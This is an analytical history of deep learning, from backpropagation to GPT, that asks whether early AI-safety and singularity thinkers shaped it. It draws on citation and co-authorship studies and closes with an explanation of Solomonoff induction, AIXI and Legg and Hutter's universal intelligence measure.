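Rumelhart and Williams worked at a cognitive science institute in San Diego, and Hinton at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private funder in California, paid for the work. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, a short version for *Nature*, Rumelhart et al. (1986) stressed that the hidden units come to represent important features of the task without anyone specifying them. This interested psychologists, and *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022)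 attributes the paper's success more to its use in psychology than to the algorithm.

Engineers in control theory, who calculate how to steer a system towards a target, had already used mathematics very similar to the algorithm's around 1960. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Seppo Linnainmaa apparently gave the first explicit and efficient version in a 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had similar methods by 1985. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after its own discovery. The group credited both men in the 1985 report.

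Paul Werbos had the idea of backpropagation more than a decade before the 1986 *Nature* paper. As a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and said it overturned the conclusions of *Perceptrons* (1969). By Werbos's account, Minsky told him it was not promising. Minsky brought up the episode himself in an interview with Olazaran and called the idea "certainly trivial" and too slow to be practical. Werbos's thesis committee did not think a paper on training networks was enough for a doctorate, so he applied the method to political forecasting instead. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to Charles Smith, the mathematician he worked under at MIT. Werbos says Smith found the idea workable but told him he was not the right person. Smith then moved to the System Development Foundation, which helped fund Rumelhart's group.

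Werbos suspected that his idea had reached that group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this, and Olazaran could not settle the question. If Werbos was right, the group's discovery was not independent, but Linnainmaa, Parker, LeCun and the control engineers still made theirs independently.

Papert later claimed that anyone could easily have done the 1986 backpropagation experiments in 1970, since they needed so little computing. Olazaran replies that the idea cannot have been obvious, because network researchers in the early 1960s had tried to train several layers and failed. But by the early 1970s Werbos had both the idea and sufficient computers and still couldn't interest influential people, so their lack of interest was the obstacle for much of the delay. Yudkowsky counts seventeen years between the perceptron and backpropagation, which seems to take Werbos's 1974 thesis as the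 end point. The paper that people read appeared twelve years later, in 1986.

### Reading digits and remembering sequences

LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988 and worked on recognising handwritten digits. A convolutional network uses the same small set of connection strengths at every position in an image. A detector for vertical strokes that looks at a patch of five by five pixels needs about 25 strengths. What the network learns about strokes in one corner applies everywhere else, whereas an ordinary network would have to learn separately what a stroke looks like in each part of the image.

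The arrangement came indirectly from biology. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to simple features and others that combine those features. According to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), this work inspired later network designs. Kunihiko Fukushima built one such network, the Neocognitron, in 1980. The historian Harry Law, in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, describes LeCun's 1989 system as a version of backpropagation applied to a similar design. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) mainly argues for building knowledge of the task into the network's structure.

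The US Postal Service supplied handwritten digits from real envelopes. In 1988 the Bell group's network misread 6 per cent of them, while the group estimated that people misread 2.5 per cent. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reported an error rate of 1 per cent. The figures are not directly comparable because the later system left about 9 per cent of the digits unclassified, presumably the hardest ones.

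AT&T had commercial reasons to pay for this research. A 1982 agreement with the government had forced it to give up its local telephone companies but allowed it to sell computers. Robert Lucky, a Bell Labs executive, recalled that the break-up ended the laboratory's "blue sky thinking". Banks began using LeCun's networks to process cheques in the mid-1990s, and at one point the networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States.

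Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked on a different problem, memory. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own activity back into itself, so earlier items can affect later ones. During training, backpropagation has to carry the error back through every step. If each step multiplies the error signal by 0.9, only about 10⁻⁴⁶ of it remains after 1,000 steps, and the network cannot learn that something at the beginning mattered. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced units in which the signal passes from step to step unchanged, along with gates that learn when to let information in and out. The network, usually called an LSTM, could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. Hochreiter was at the Technical University of Munich and Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, and a German Research Foundation grant supported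 the work.

### The years out of fashion, and CIFAR

A newer method, the support vector machine, then did better than backpropagation at reading handwritten digits, which had been the best example of what neural networks could do. It also had more elegant mathematics, and Hinton recalled that the machine learning community "really lost interest" in neural networks. The networks also did badly on larger and more complex images. A few groups kept working on them, led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Schmidhuber in Lugano.

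The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported several of these researchers. It funds long-running groups of researchers at different universities, and counts Hinton among the first members of its first programme, on AI and robotics, which began in 1983. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start another programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. The proposal's aim, quoted in CIFAR (2024), was to "fully realize how the brain learns and interprets visual information" and to build machines that learn in similar ways. CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008 and 2014, according to its *Learning in Machines & Brains*, so the support began when neural networks were unfashionable and continued after they became successful.

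CIFAR's own account may overstate its role. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’*, writes that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun "came together at CIFAR in 2004". But LeCun had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before he joined Bell Labs, and he and Bengio had both worked on the cheque reader. CIFAR gave three people who already believed in neural networks a reason to keep meeting when few others were interested in them.

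Two years into the programme, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh described a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model the images, the second learns to model the first layer's activity, and so on, without labelled data. A slower procedure then adjusts the whole network. They favoured learning from the images themselves because describing an image takes many more bits than naming one of ten digits. Naming a digit takes only about 3.3 bits, so a label can do little to determine the values of many connections. They also noted that their network had about as many connections as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, and suggested that competing with human vision might take much bigger networks.

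Canadian research agencies and the Gatsby Charitable Foundation in Britain paid for that work. The technique did not last, since the network that won in 2012 learned directly from labelled images. The technique still mattered because it persuaded some researchers, including the reader who remembered Hinton's 2007 lecture as a leap, that they could train deep networks.

### Game chips, ImageNet and AlexNet

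The hardware for deep learning came from video games. A graphics processor draws a three-dimensional scene many times a second by using hundreds of small calculating units in parallel, each working on a different part of the screen. The arithmetic of a neural network can be divided in the same way, because each unit in a layer can be calculated independently of the others. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics processors for other purposes. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking of scientific work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks. Investors disliked the expense, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent by the end of 2008.

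Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network to recognise speech. Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. He then wrote to Nvidia asking for a free one, but the company refused.

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who was not working on neural networks either. As a doctoral student, she had built a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs improved with larger and more varied sets. At Princeton in 2007, she decided to collect pictures of nearly all the kinds of object people recognise, because she was struck by an estimate that there were roughly 30,000. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that student assistants would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. They finished in two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk,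 an online market for small tasks, and had three people check each of the 14 million pictures.

A mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far". When she presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave her a poster instead of a talk. She then started an annual contest on a smaller version with 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won the first two years with small improvements. Much of this account comes from Li's memoir, and she may exaggerate the early doubts because ImageNet later succeeded. But the poster and the modest early results fit the lack of interest she describes.

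In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet was similar in design to LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable values, whereas a network he described in 1998 had 60,000. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained it on two graphics cards made for gamers. After the team presented its result, LeCun stood up and called it proof. Google bought the three researchers' company for $44 million within months.

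### From attention to GPT

After 2012 companies did much more of the work, and new methods followed one another quickly.

Neural networks for translation used to read a sentence word by word and compress it into a fixed-length list of numbers, from which they produced the translation. This worked poorly for long sentences. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio proposed keeping a separate list for each word and using all of them during translation, a method now called attention. To produce each word, the network gives every source word a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the lists. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network learns the scoring by backpropagation along with everything else. The inventors of attention worked mainly in Montreal, with money from Canadian public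 agencies and CIFAR.

In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research's laboratory in Beijing found that adding layers to an image network could make it worse even on its training examples, so the problem was not simply overfitting. They changed each block of layers so that it calculates a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on x + F(x). If a block is not needed, it can learn to make F(x) zero, and the error signal has a direct path backwards through the x. Their residual networks, with up to 152 layers, won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57 per cent. Schmidhuber's group had published a similar design about seven months earlier, with gates like those in an LSTM on the shortcut that carries x.

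Recurrent networks had another weakness, which was that they could not begin on the tenth word before finishing the ninth, so they wasted most of a graphics processor. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, nearly all at Google, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their design, the Transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score that word i gives word j is

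q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the lists. Weights calculated from the scores then determine how much of each word's value goes into the next layer. In "the ladder fell because it was wet", the network can learn to give "ladder" a high weight when it processes "it". During training it can process all the words at the same time. Vaswani and his colleagues set a record for English-to-German translation after three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Google, which ran a large translation service, paid.

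Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI, including Sutskever, released the first GPT in June 2018. They wanted a system that could handle many language tasks without a large labelled dataset for each one. They trained a Transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it briefly on each task. It beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve benchmarks. Predicting words from statistics was an old idea. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM improved speech recognition by using the probabilities of one word following another, which it estimated partly from 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, IBM began speech research to find new uses for its mainframe computers.

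### Why the early thinkers had so little part

Neural network researchers and the early AI-safety and singularity thinkers seldom read each other's work. The researchers published in journals and at NeurIPS, a conference on neural networks and machine learning that began in 1987. The early thinkers wrote on mailing lists and blogs and in popular books. A network researcher reading the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 would have learned nothing new about backpropagation.

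The researchers who developed deep learning also had different training from Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had no practice in getting neural networks to learn. Hinton had studied psychology and AI, Rumelhart was a psychologist, and LeCun and Bengio had trained in engineering as well as computer science. By 2012 each of the surviving neural-network groups had decades of such practice, and nobody could have learned much of what they knew from general arguments about intelligence.

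In the 1980s, the groups differed in their access to data and machines. Bell Labs had handwritten zip codes from Postal Service mail and designed its own chips. Access explains less around 2010, because outside teams could enter Li's ImageNet contest, and the network that won in 2012 ran on two gaming graphics cards that a keen programmer on LessWrong could have afforded.

The difference in method probably mattered more. Li's contest won skeptics over to an unpopular idea because, without accepting any theory of the mind, they could see that an error rate of 15.3 percent was better than 26.2 percent. The early thinkers argued from concepts about machines that did not exist, so they had no test set or score. Good and Yudkowsky could disagree for decades about whether resemblance to the brain mattered, and neither had an experiment that would have settled it. Their subject partly required this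 approach, since nobody can measure a superintelligence's behavior in advance. But as a result, their writing rarely contained anything a network builder could try.

One difficulty for these explanations is that most academic AI researchers missed deep learning too, although they had the right training, good computers, research students and a habit of measuring results. By the 1980s AI textbooks had dropped neural networks, and the standard textbook of the 1990s gave them one chapter out of 27. A student who took Princeton's AI course in autumn 2008 came away thinking neural networks were an unimportant area of research, while Li's team was creating ImageNet in the same building. Li recalls that in 2012 most of her field still saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". The revival took place largely outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The AI and machine learning communities had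 grown so far apart that when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

The early thinkers' lack of laboratories and technical training would have made it hard for them to contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because most people who had those advantages did not contribute either. The successful groups had committed themselves to neural networks early and kept going when the evidence looked poor, which few people in any field do. If one AI researcher in a hundred had kept working on deep networks through the 2000s, then among thirty early thinkers with the same odds, the expected number would have been 0.3. Their absence can therefore largely be explained without assuming that belief in the singularity made them more or less likely to contribute.

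Academic AI researchers differed from the early thinkers in two ways. They produced useful work outside neural network research, such as the support vector machines that served as a baseline for AlexNet. They could also switch to neural networks quickly after 2012, because they already knew how to program, measure results and publish. MIRI did not make the same switch because it doubted that anyone could make such networks safe, however well they performed.

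### How much hung on one person?

Merton's view that most discoveries have several authors fits this history well. At least four people or groups worked out backpropagation. Fukushima published the main structure of the convolutional network nine years before LeCun trained one with backpropagation, and Schmidhuber's group published shortcuts between layers shortly before Microsoft did. Researchers at Microsoft trained a convolutional network on a graphics processor in 2006, before CUDA was available. Schmidhuber's laboratory won a traffic-sign contest with networks trained on graphics processors in 2011, a year before AlexNet. Without the person who gets the credit, most of these methods would have arrived a year or two later.

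Backpropagation shows why such lists can mislead. Werbos had the method in the early 1970s, but it had almost no effect on neural network research for more than a decade. Olazaran prefers to avoid the word "discovery" because he thinks an idea counts as one only once its supporters have won the argument over it. The counterfactual test should use the date when a method came into general use, which depends on persuasion, reputation and money as well as on who had the idea. Without Rumelhart and Hinton, Parker's or LeCun's version might have stayed as obscure as Werbos's for some years.

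ImageNet is the strongest case for one person's importance. Nobody else was building an image dataset on that scale, Fei-Fei Li's colleagues advised against it, and the project nearly ran out of money. Without her, image recognition researchers might have waited several years for a comparable test. But neural networks were also starting to succeed at speech recognition. In 2009, Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of his students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. Without ImageNet, deep learning would probably have spread somewhat later, from speech instead of images, and researchers might have paid more attention to sound and language and less to images.

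If deep learning's timing depended on anyone's persistence, it was that of Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, Jensen Huang, who bet on CUDA, and Geoffrey Hinton, who long defended neural networks. Accounts of their work trace Li's decision to an estimate about human vision, Huang's to a market for scientific computing and Hinton's to an interest in how brains learn, not to any theory of a coming singularity. Early AI-safety and singularity thinkers also didn't fund any of the main steps up to the Transformer. Without them, the technical work up to 2017 would probably have gone much the same, at nearly the same dates.

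GPT is a less clear case. Two months before it appeared, OpenAI had published a charter that named AGI as its goal, which none of the other employers had done when they paid for the earlier steps. Still, GPT's technique looks like a short step from existing work. Earlier in 2018 two other teams, one of them at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had trained recurrent networks to predict words and reused them for other tasks, and Google had already published the Transformer. Google's own version, BERT, followed in October, but its developers had read the GPT paper, so the date does not show when they would have built it independently. Someone else would probably have combined this kind of training with the Transformer within about a year.

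## What do citation and co-authorship records show?

A paper's reference list shows which earlier work its authors chose to acknowledge, and its author list shows who worked together. Researchers have counted both on a large scale in AI. None of the studies below was designed to measure the early thinkers' influence on deep learning, but they provide indirect evidence, and individual reference lists add a little more.

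### How a co-citation map works

Two authors are "co-cited" when a later paper cites both of them. To make a map, researchers collect a large set of papers and count how often each pair of authors turns up in the same reference list. Write a_pi = 1 if paper p cites author i, and 0 otherwise. The link between authors i and j then has the strength

C_ij = Σ_p a_pi a_pj.

Suppose there are only four papers. One cites Hinton and LeCun, one cites Hinton, LeCun and Minsky, and two cite Minsky and McCarthy. Hinton and LeCun have a link of strength 2, as do Minsky and McCarthy. Minsky also has links of strength 1 to Hinton and to LeCun. A computer program then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It would put Hinton and LeCun in one group and Minsky and McCarthy in the other, cutting links with a combined strength of 2 out of 6. If a fifth paper cited only Vinge,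 he would have no links.

The map shows how later writers grouped these people. It does not show that the people in a group read or agreed with each other, since a writer may cite one author to criticize another.

### The two camps in AI research

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières made a map of this kind for AI in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018). In February 2018 they took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" from Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and mapped the 100 authors these publications cited most. The map shows two groups. One centers on neural networks and includes Rumelhart, LeCun, Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield. The other centers on symbolic AI, the rule-based approach that Yudkowsky called classical, and includes McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon.

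Both groups include people who opposed or competed with the group's main approach. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers who attacked symbolic AI, are in the symbolic group. Vladimir Vapnik is in the same group as the neural network researchers, although the support vector machine, which he helped invent, made their work less popular.

In their text, Cardon and colleagues pick out fifteen people from the map. Good, Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg are not among them. The closest to them are Rodney Brooks, who spoke at a Singularity Summit, and Minsky, who was scientific adviser on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but both were well known for their own AI research. The absence of the early thinkers from the fifteen is weak evidence about their influence, because the map has 85 other authors and Cardon and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a different dispute.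 Even a place among the hundred would not prove much, because lawyers and philosophers also write papers that mention artificial intelligence, and they could make Bostrom highly cited without any network researcher having read him.

Cardon and colleagues also compared the two camps over time, using 65,522 publications on symbolic methods and 106,278 on neural networks. They found that neural networks led in the 1940s and 1950s, symbolic AI led from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks clearly led again from the mid-1990s. The mid-1990s date is surprising because neural networks were then entering their worst years. A computer vision researcher told the team that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work. He also remembered that nobody at his laboratory wanted to have lunch with LeCun, who was visiting as a guest professor.

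Hindsight is probably the explanation, because the chart seems to place each cited work at its publication date, regardless of when it was cited. Researchers who cited the LSTM paper in 2016 would therefore raise the score of neural networks for 1997. Such citation counts show which old work became useful later, and can hide how little attention it received at the time.

### The gap between safety and ethics

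Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to study how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who work on matters such as bias, privacy and accountability. They found that safety researchers mostly write papers with one another. This could easily be mistaken for evidence of a gap between safety and deep learning, which they did not measure.

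The researchers searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then judged whether safety or ethics was the main topic of each matching paper, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The researchers classed authors as "pure safety" if their papers matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. The network covers the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers.

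The main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same kind. For safety authors taken alone the figure was 73.5 per cent, and for ethics authors 68.2 per cent. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the arithmetic explains it. For every link between a safety author and an ethics author, 73.5 per cent implies 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety, and 68.2 per cent implies about 2.14 within ethics. The overall share is then

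(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831.

The three figures are consistent only if the calculation leaves out the mixed authors, who were 51 per cent of the network. The remaining authors do collaborate within their own group more than chance would predict, since pairing them at random would put about half the links within a group. But saying that four out of five collaborations stay within one group is misleading, because half of the researchers work in both.

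Some other results are also less dramatic than they sound. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities. (The abstract gives a similar figure for 5 per cent of papers, but the table counts authors.) When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so the divide between the two fields explains little of the concentration. The figure fell to 77.0 per cent when they rewired the links at random but left each author with the same number, so the pattern of links in this particular network explains more. Paths of five steps or fewer connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, below the 21.5 per cent expected by chance, but they connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics.

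The study's most useful evidence about the early thinkers' influence is that many of its papers came from NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning and similar meetings. By the 2020s, then, safety researchers were publishing in the same places as the people who build neural networks. They were still a small minority, since only 1,038 of 15,407 NeurIPS papers (about 7 per cent) passed both filters, and that count includes ethics as well as safety. The study cannot show whether the two fields were in contact before 2017, when researchers developed most of the methods described in the previous section.

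Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and they credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, with turning those worries into a technical programme. They make both claims in their historical introduction, and their network analysis does not test either one.

### How large and how old is the safety literature?

Two surveys suggest that little safety research was published before deep learning's main advances, when it would have had to appear to influence them through ordinary publication. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, whose search ended in November 2023, found growth from 2016 and assumed that the spread of deep learning was partly responsible. AlexNet dates from 2012,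 and attention had also appeared by 2015. This timing suggests much more clearly that deep learning stimulated published safety research than that safety research stimulated deep learning.

The surveys use "AI safety" very broadly. Juric and colleagues included fairness, privacy and methods for explaining a program's decisions. The journal with the most technical papers, 249, was *Expert Systems with Applications*. "Machine learning" was a keyword on 3,052 of the publications and "deep learning" on 1,910. Far fewer publications covered two subjects closer to the early thinkers' worries, which were how to make sure that people can interrupt a machine and how to stop it from earning its reward in ways nobody intended.

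Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a similar pattern. They started with 2,666 papers from databases and 117 found by following up influential work, and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as training examples with the wrong label. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included work on machines that accept correction and on what happens when a machine can rewrite its own code, which had been one of Yudkowsky's main subjects. They concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary engineering safety.

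Their search method partly explains this result. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" matches many papers on classifying messy data by people who may never have considered themselves safety researchers. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related technical forum, which they list as a limitation. Juric and colleagues likewise warn that much interesting work appears only in preprints, blogs and comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research for security reasons. The surveys therefore show that safety was a small academic field before 2015, but they don't measure how many people were reading about it elsewhere.

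### A small check of reference lists

The best place to look for technical influence is in the papers that introduced a method. This is only a small check of the reference lists of two such papers, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which introduced attention, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks. It covers citations of eight people: Good, Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised the measure of universal intelligence with Legg. Schmidhuber has his own column because he belongs to both the deep learning and singularity communities.

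| Paper | Entries in the list | Entries by any of the eight | Entries co-written by Schmidhuber | Purpose of the Schmidhuber citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* | 29 | 0 | 1, on the LSTM | To compare the network's memory units with an earlier design |
| *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* | 50 | 0 | 3, one on the LSTM and two on highway networks | Highway networks serve as a rival design, with error rates for comparison |

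The one early thinker who appears in the lists is cited for his work on neural networks, and neither list has an entry on the singularity or superintelligence. Most of the entries are recent technical work, with 18 of the 29 and 30 of the 50 dating from 2012 or later. The researchers also cited older work and work from other fields when they had a use for it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio cite a 1991 diploma thesis in German by Hochreiter on how the error signal fades in recurrent networks. Kaiming He and his colleagues cite a tutorial on multigrid methods, which mathematicians use to solve large systems of equations.

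Two reference lists are a tiny sample, and both come from papers on narrow tasks, translation and image recognition. A laboratory that hoped to build AGI might cite different things. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) came from such a laboratory, DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded, but it reports a conventional starting point. Volodymyr Mnih and his colleagues write that they began from TD-Gammon, a program that had learned to play backgammon twenty years earlier, and wondered what better hardware and newer networks could add.

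*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how a language model's error falls as the model grows. These two papers, together with the attention and residual-network papers, have 25 authors, none of whom is among the eight. Early thinkers did co-write some deep learning papers. Legg is an author of the 2015 version of the Atari work in *Nature* and of a 2017 paper on training networks from human preferences.

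The scaling-law paper also has a less direct connection to AI safety through its last author, Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* four years earlier. Co-authorship shows that he worked on both subjects, but not whether his concern about safety led him to study scaling.

### Is silence evidence of no influence?

How much an absent citation means depends on how likely a citation would have been if there had been an influence. Let c be the chance that researchers cite a source that did influence them, and f the chance that they cite it anyway, out of courtesy or for background. If they do not cite it, the odds that it influenced them change by a factor of

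(1 − c) / (1 − f).

If they do cite it, the odds change by a factor of c/f. Suppose, for illustration, that f is 0.01. Researchers who borrow a method usually say so, so c might be 0.9, and finding no citation would cut the odds to about a tenth of what they were. For a book that made someone choose a career in AI, c might be only 0.05, and finding no citation would cut the odds only to 96 per cent of what they were.

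Even for methods, c is less than 1. Neither list in the small check includes the 1986 paper on backpropagation by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, although both networks learned by backpropagation. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", which happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. The early thinkers' absence is hard to explain this way, because network researchers would first have had to adopt a technique of Good's or Yudkowsky's so widely that it no longer needed a citation, and the history of the main methods contains no such technique.

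Courtesy citations cause the opposite error. Roytburg and Miller cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but only to explain where AI safety came from. Their method comes from the study of social networks. A citation count would list both books as influences on their paper, though neither contributed to the analysis. Safety papers often introduce the field this way, so f may be quite high among them, and a citation of Bostrom there is weak evidence that he shaped the research. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations partly because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect sign of how researchers receive each other's ideas.

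Citlists also record informal sources incompletely. Researchers can cite a blog post, as Roytburg and Miller do with one from the Alignment Forum, but a conversation appears only in the acknowledgements, if at all. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio thank five people by name at the end of their paper without explaining what each contributed.

People may also keep quiet about a connection that would embarrass them. Cardon and colleagues give two examples from AI's history. McCarthy said that he coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid being associated with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and with its founder, Norbert Wiener. In the 1980s Rumelhart's group called its approach "parallel distributed processing" because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. In 2008 the singularity had an even worse reputation among academics, so a young researcher inspired by Kurzweil would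 have had good reason not to mention him to a reviewer.

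## Did theories of universal intelligence reach deep learning?

The theory of universal intelligence is the part of the early thinkers' work most likely to have influenced deep learning's methods. It describes mathematically how an ideal machine would learn and act, so it was more useful to programmers than an essay on the singularity. Some of the people who developed it later worked on neural networks at DeepMind. The theory may have reached deep learning through DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. It may also have done so through a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia, because that text became a common test for language models.

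### Solomonoff's weights and Hutter's ideal agent

The theory starts from the problem that observations alone cannot settle which rule correctly predicts what comes next. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives these four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference that philosophers call Occam's razor.

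In 1964 Ray Solomonoff made the preference exact. He treated each possible explanation as a computer program that prints the data seen so far and then continues. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If the program for the even numbers took 20 bits and the program for the longer formula took 50, the first would get 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as much weight. The predictor keeps every program that fits the data and adds up the weights behind each possible next number. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether one still running will ever print the right output.

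Marcus Hutter extended the scheme from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action in each round and receives an observation and a reward. Write x for an observation and reward together, r for the reward alone, and m for the number of further rounds the agent looks ahead. At time t, AIXI picks the action

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{x_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{x_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

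The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum gives the weight of an imagined future, and it covers every program q that would have produced the agent's whole history and would then produce that future. The square brackets contain the total reward the agent would collect in that future. The alternating sums and maximums average over what the environment might do, with the agent making the best choice at each later step. AIXI therefore combines a learner, which weighs explanations of the world, with a planner, which searches through possible futures.

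Hutter proved that such a learner makes few mistakes in total. If the shortest program describing the true environment is K bits long, the expected sum of the learner's squared prediction errors over all time is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K. For a 100-bit program, that limit is about 69. But this guarantee requires unlimited computing power. Hutter called AIXI intractable and proposed it as a "gold standard" for AGI research, according to *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010).

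### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to score agents other than AIXI. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that an agent π can expect to collect in an environment μ, with the rewards scaled so that they never add up to more than 1. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

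where the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. AIXI has the highest possible score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low one, because it plays only chess and chess takes too many bits to describe to carry much weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

Two small environments, adapted from their examples, show how the sum works. In each round k, the agent presses button A or B. In the alternation game, it earns 2^(−k) whenever it presses a different button from the round before. In the slide game, it starts at the bottom of a slide. If it presses B, it rests there and earns only 2^(−k−4). If it presses A, it climbs up and earns nothing, but in the next round it slides down whichever button it presses and earns 2^(−k). The best possible total is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 in the alternation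 game and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 in the slide game.

Suppose the alternation game takes 10 bits to describe and the slide game takes 12. Rewards in the alternation game then count four times as much. The last column multiplies each score by 2¹² to keep the numbers readable.

| Agent | Alternation game | Slide game | Weighted score × 2¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses A | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
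| Knows the rules but seeks only the next reward | 1/2 | 1/16 | 2.06 |
| Presses A, B, A, B and so on | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.33 |

The agent that always presses A earns more than five times as much on the slide as the shortsighted agent, but its overall score is only about a sixth as high because it fails at the simpler game. The agent that alternates gets the best possible score in both games while ignoring everything it observes. With only two environments, a fixed habit that happens to suit both can look like general intelligence. Legg and Hutter sum over so many environments because any fixed habit will fail in a great number of them.

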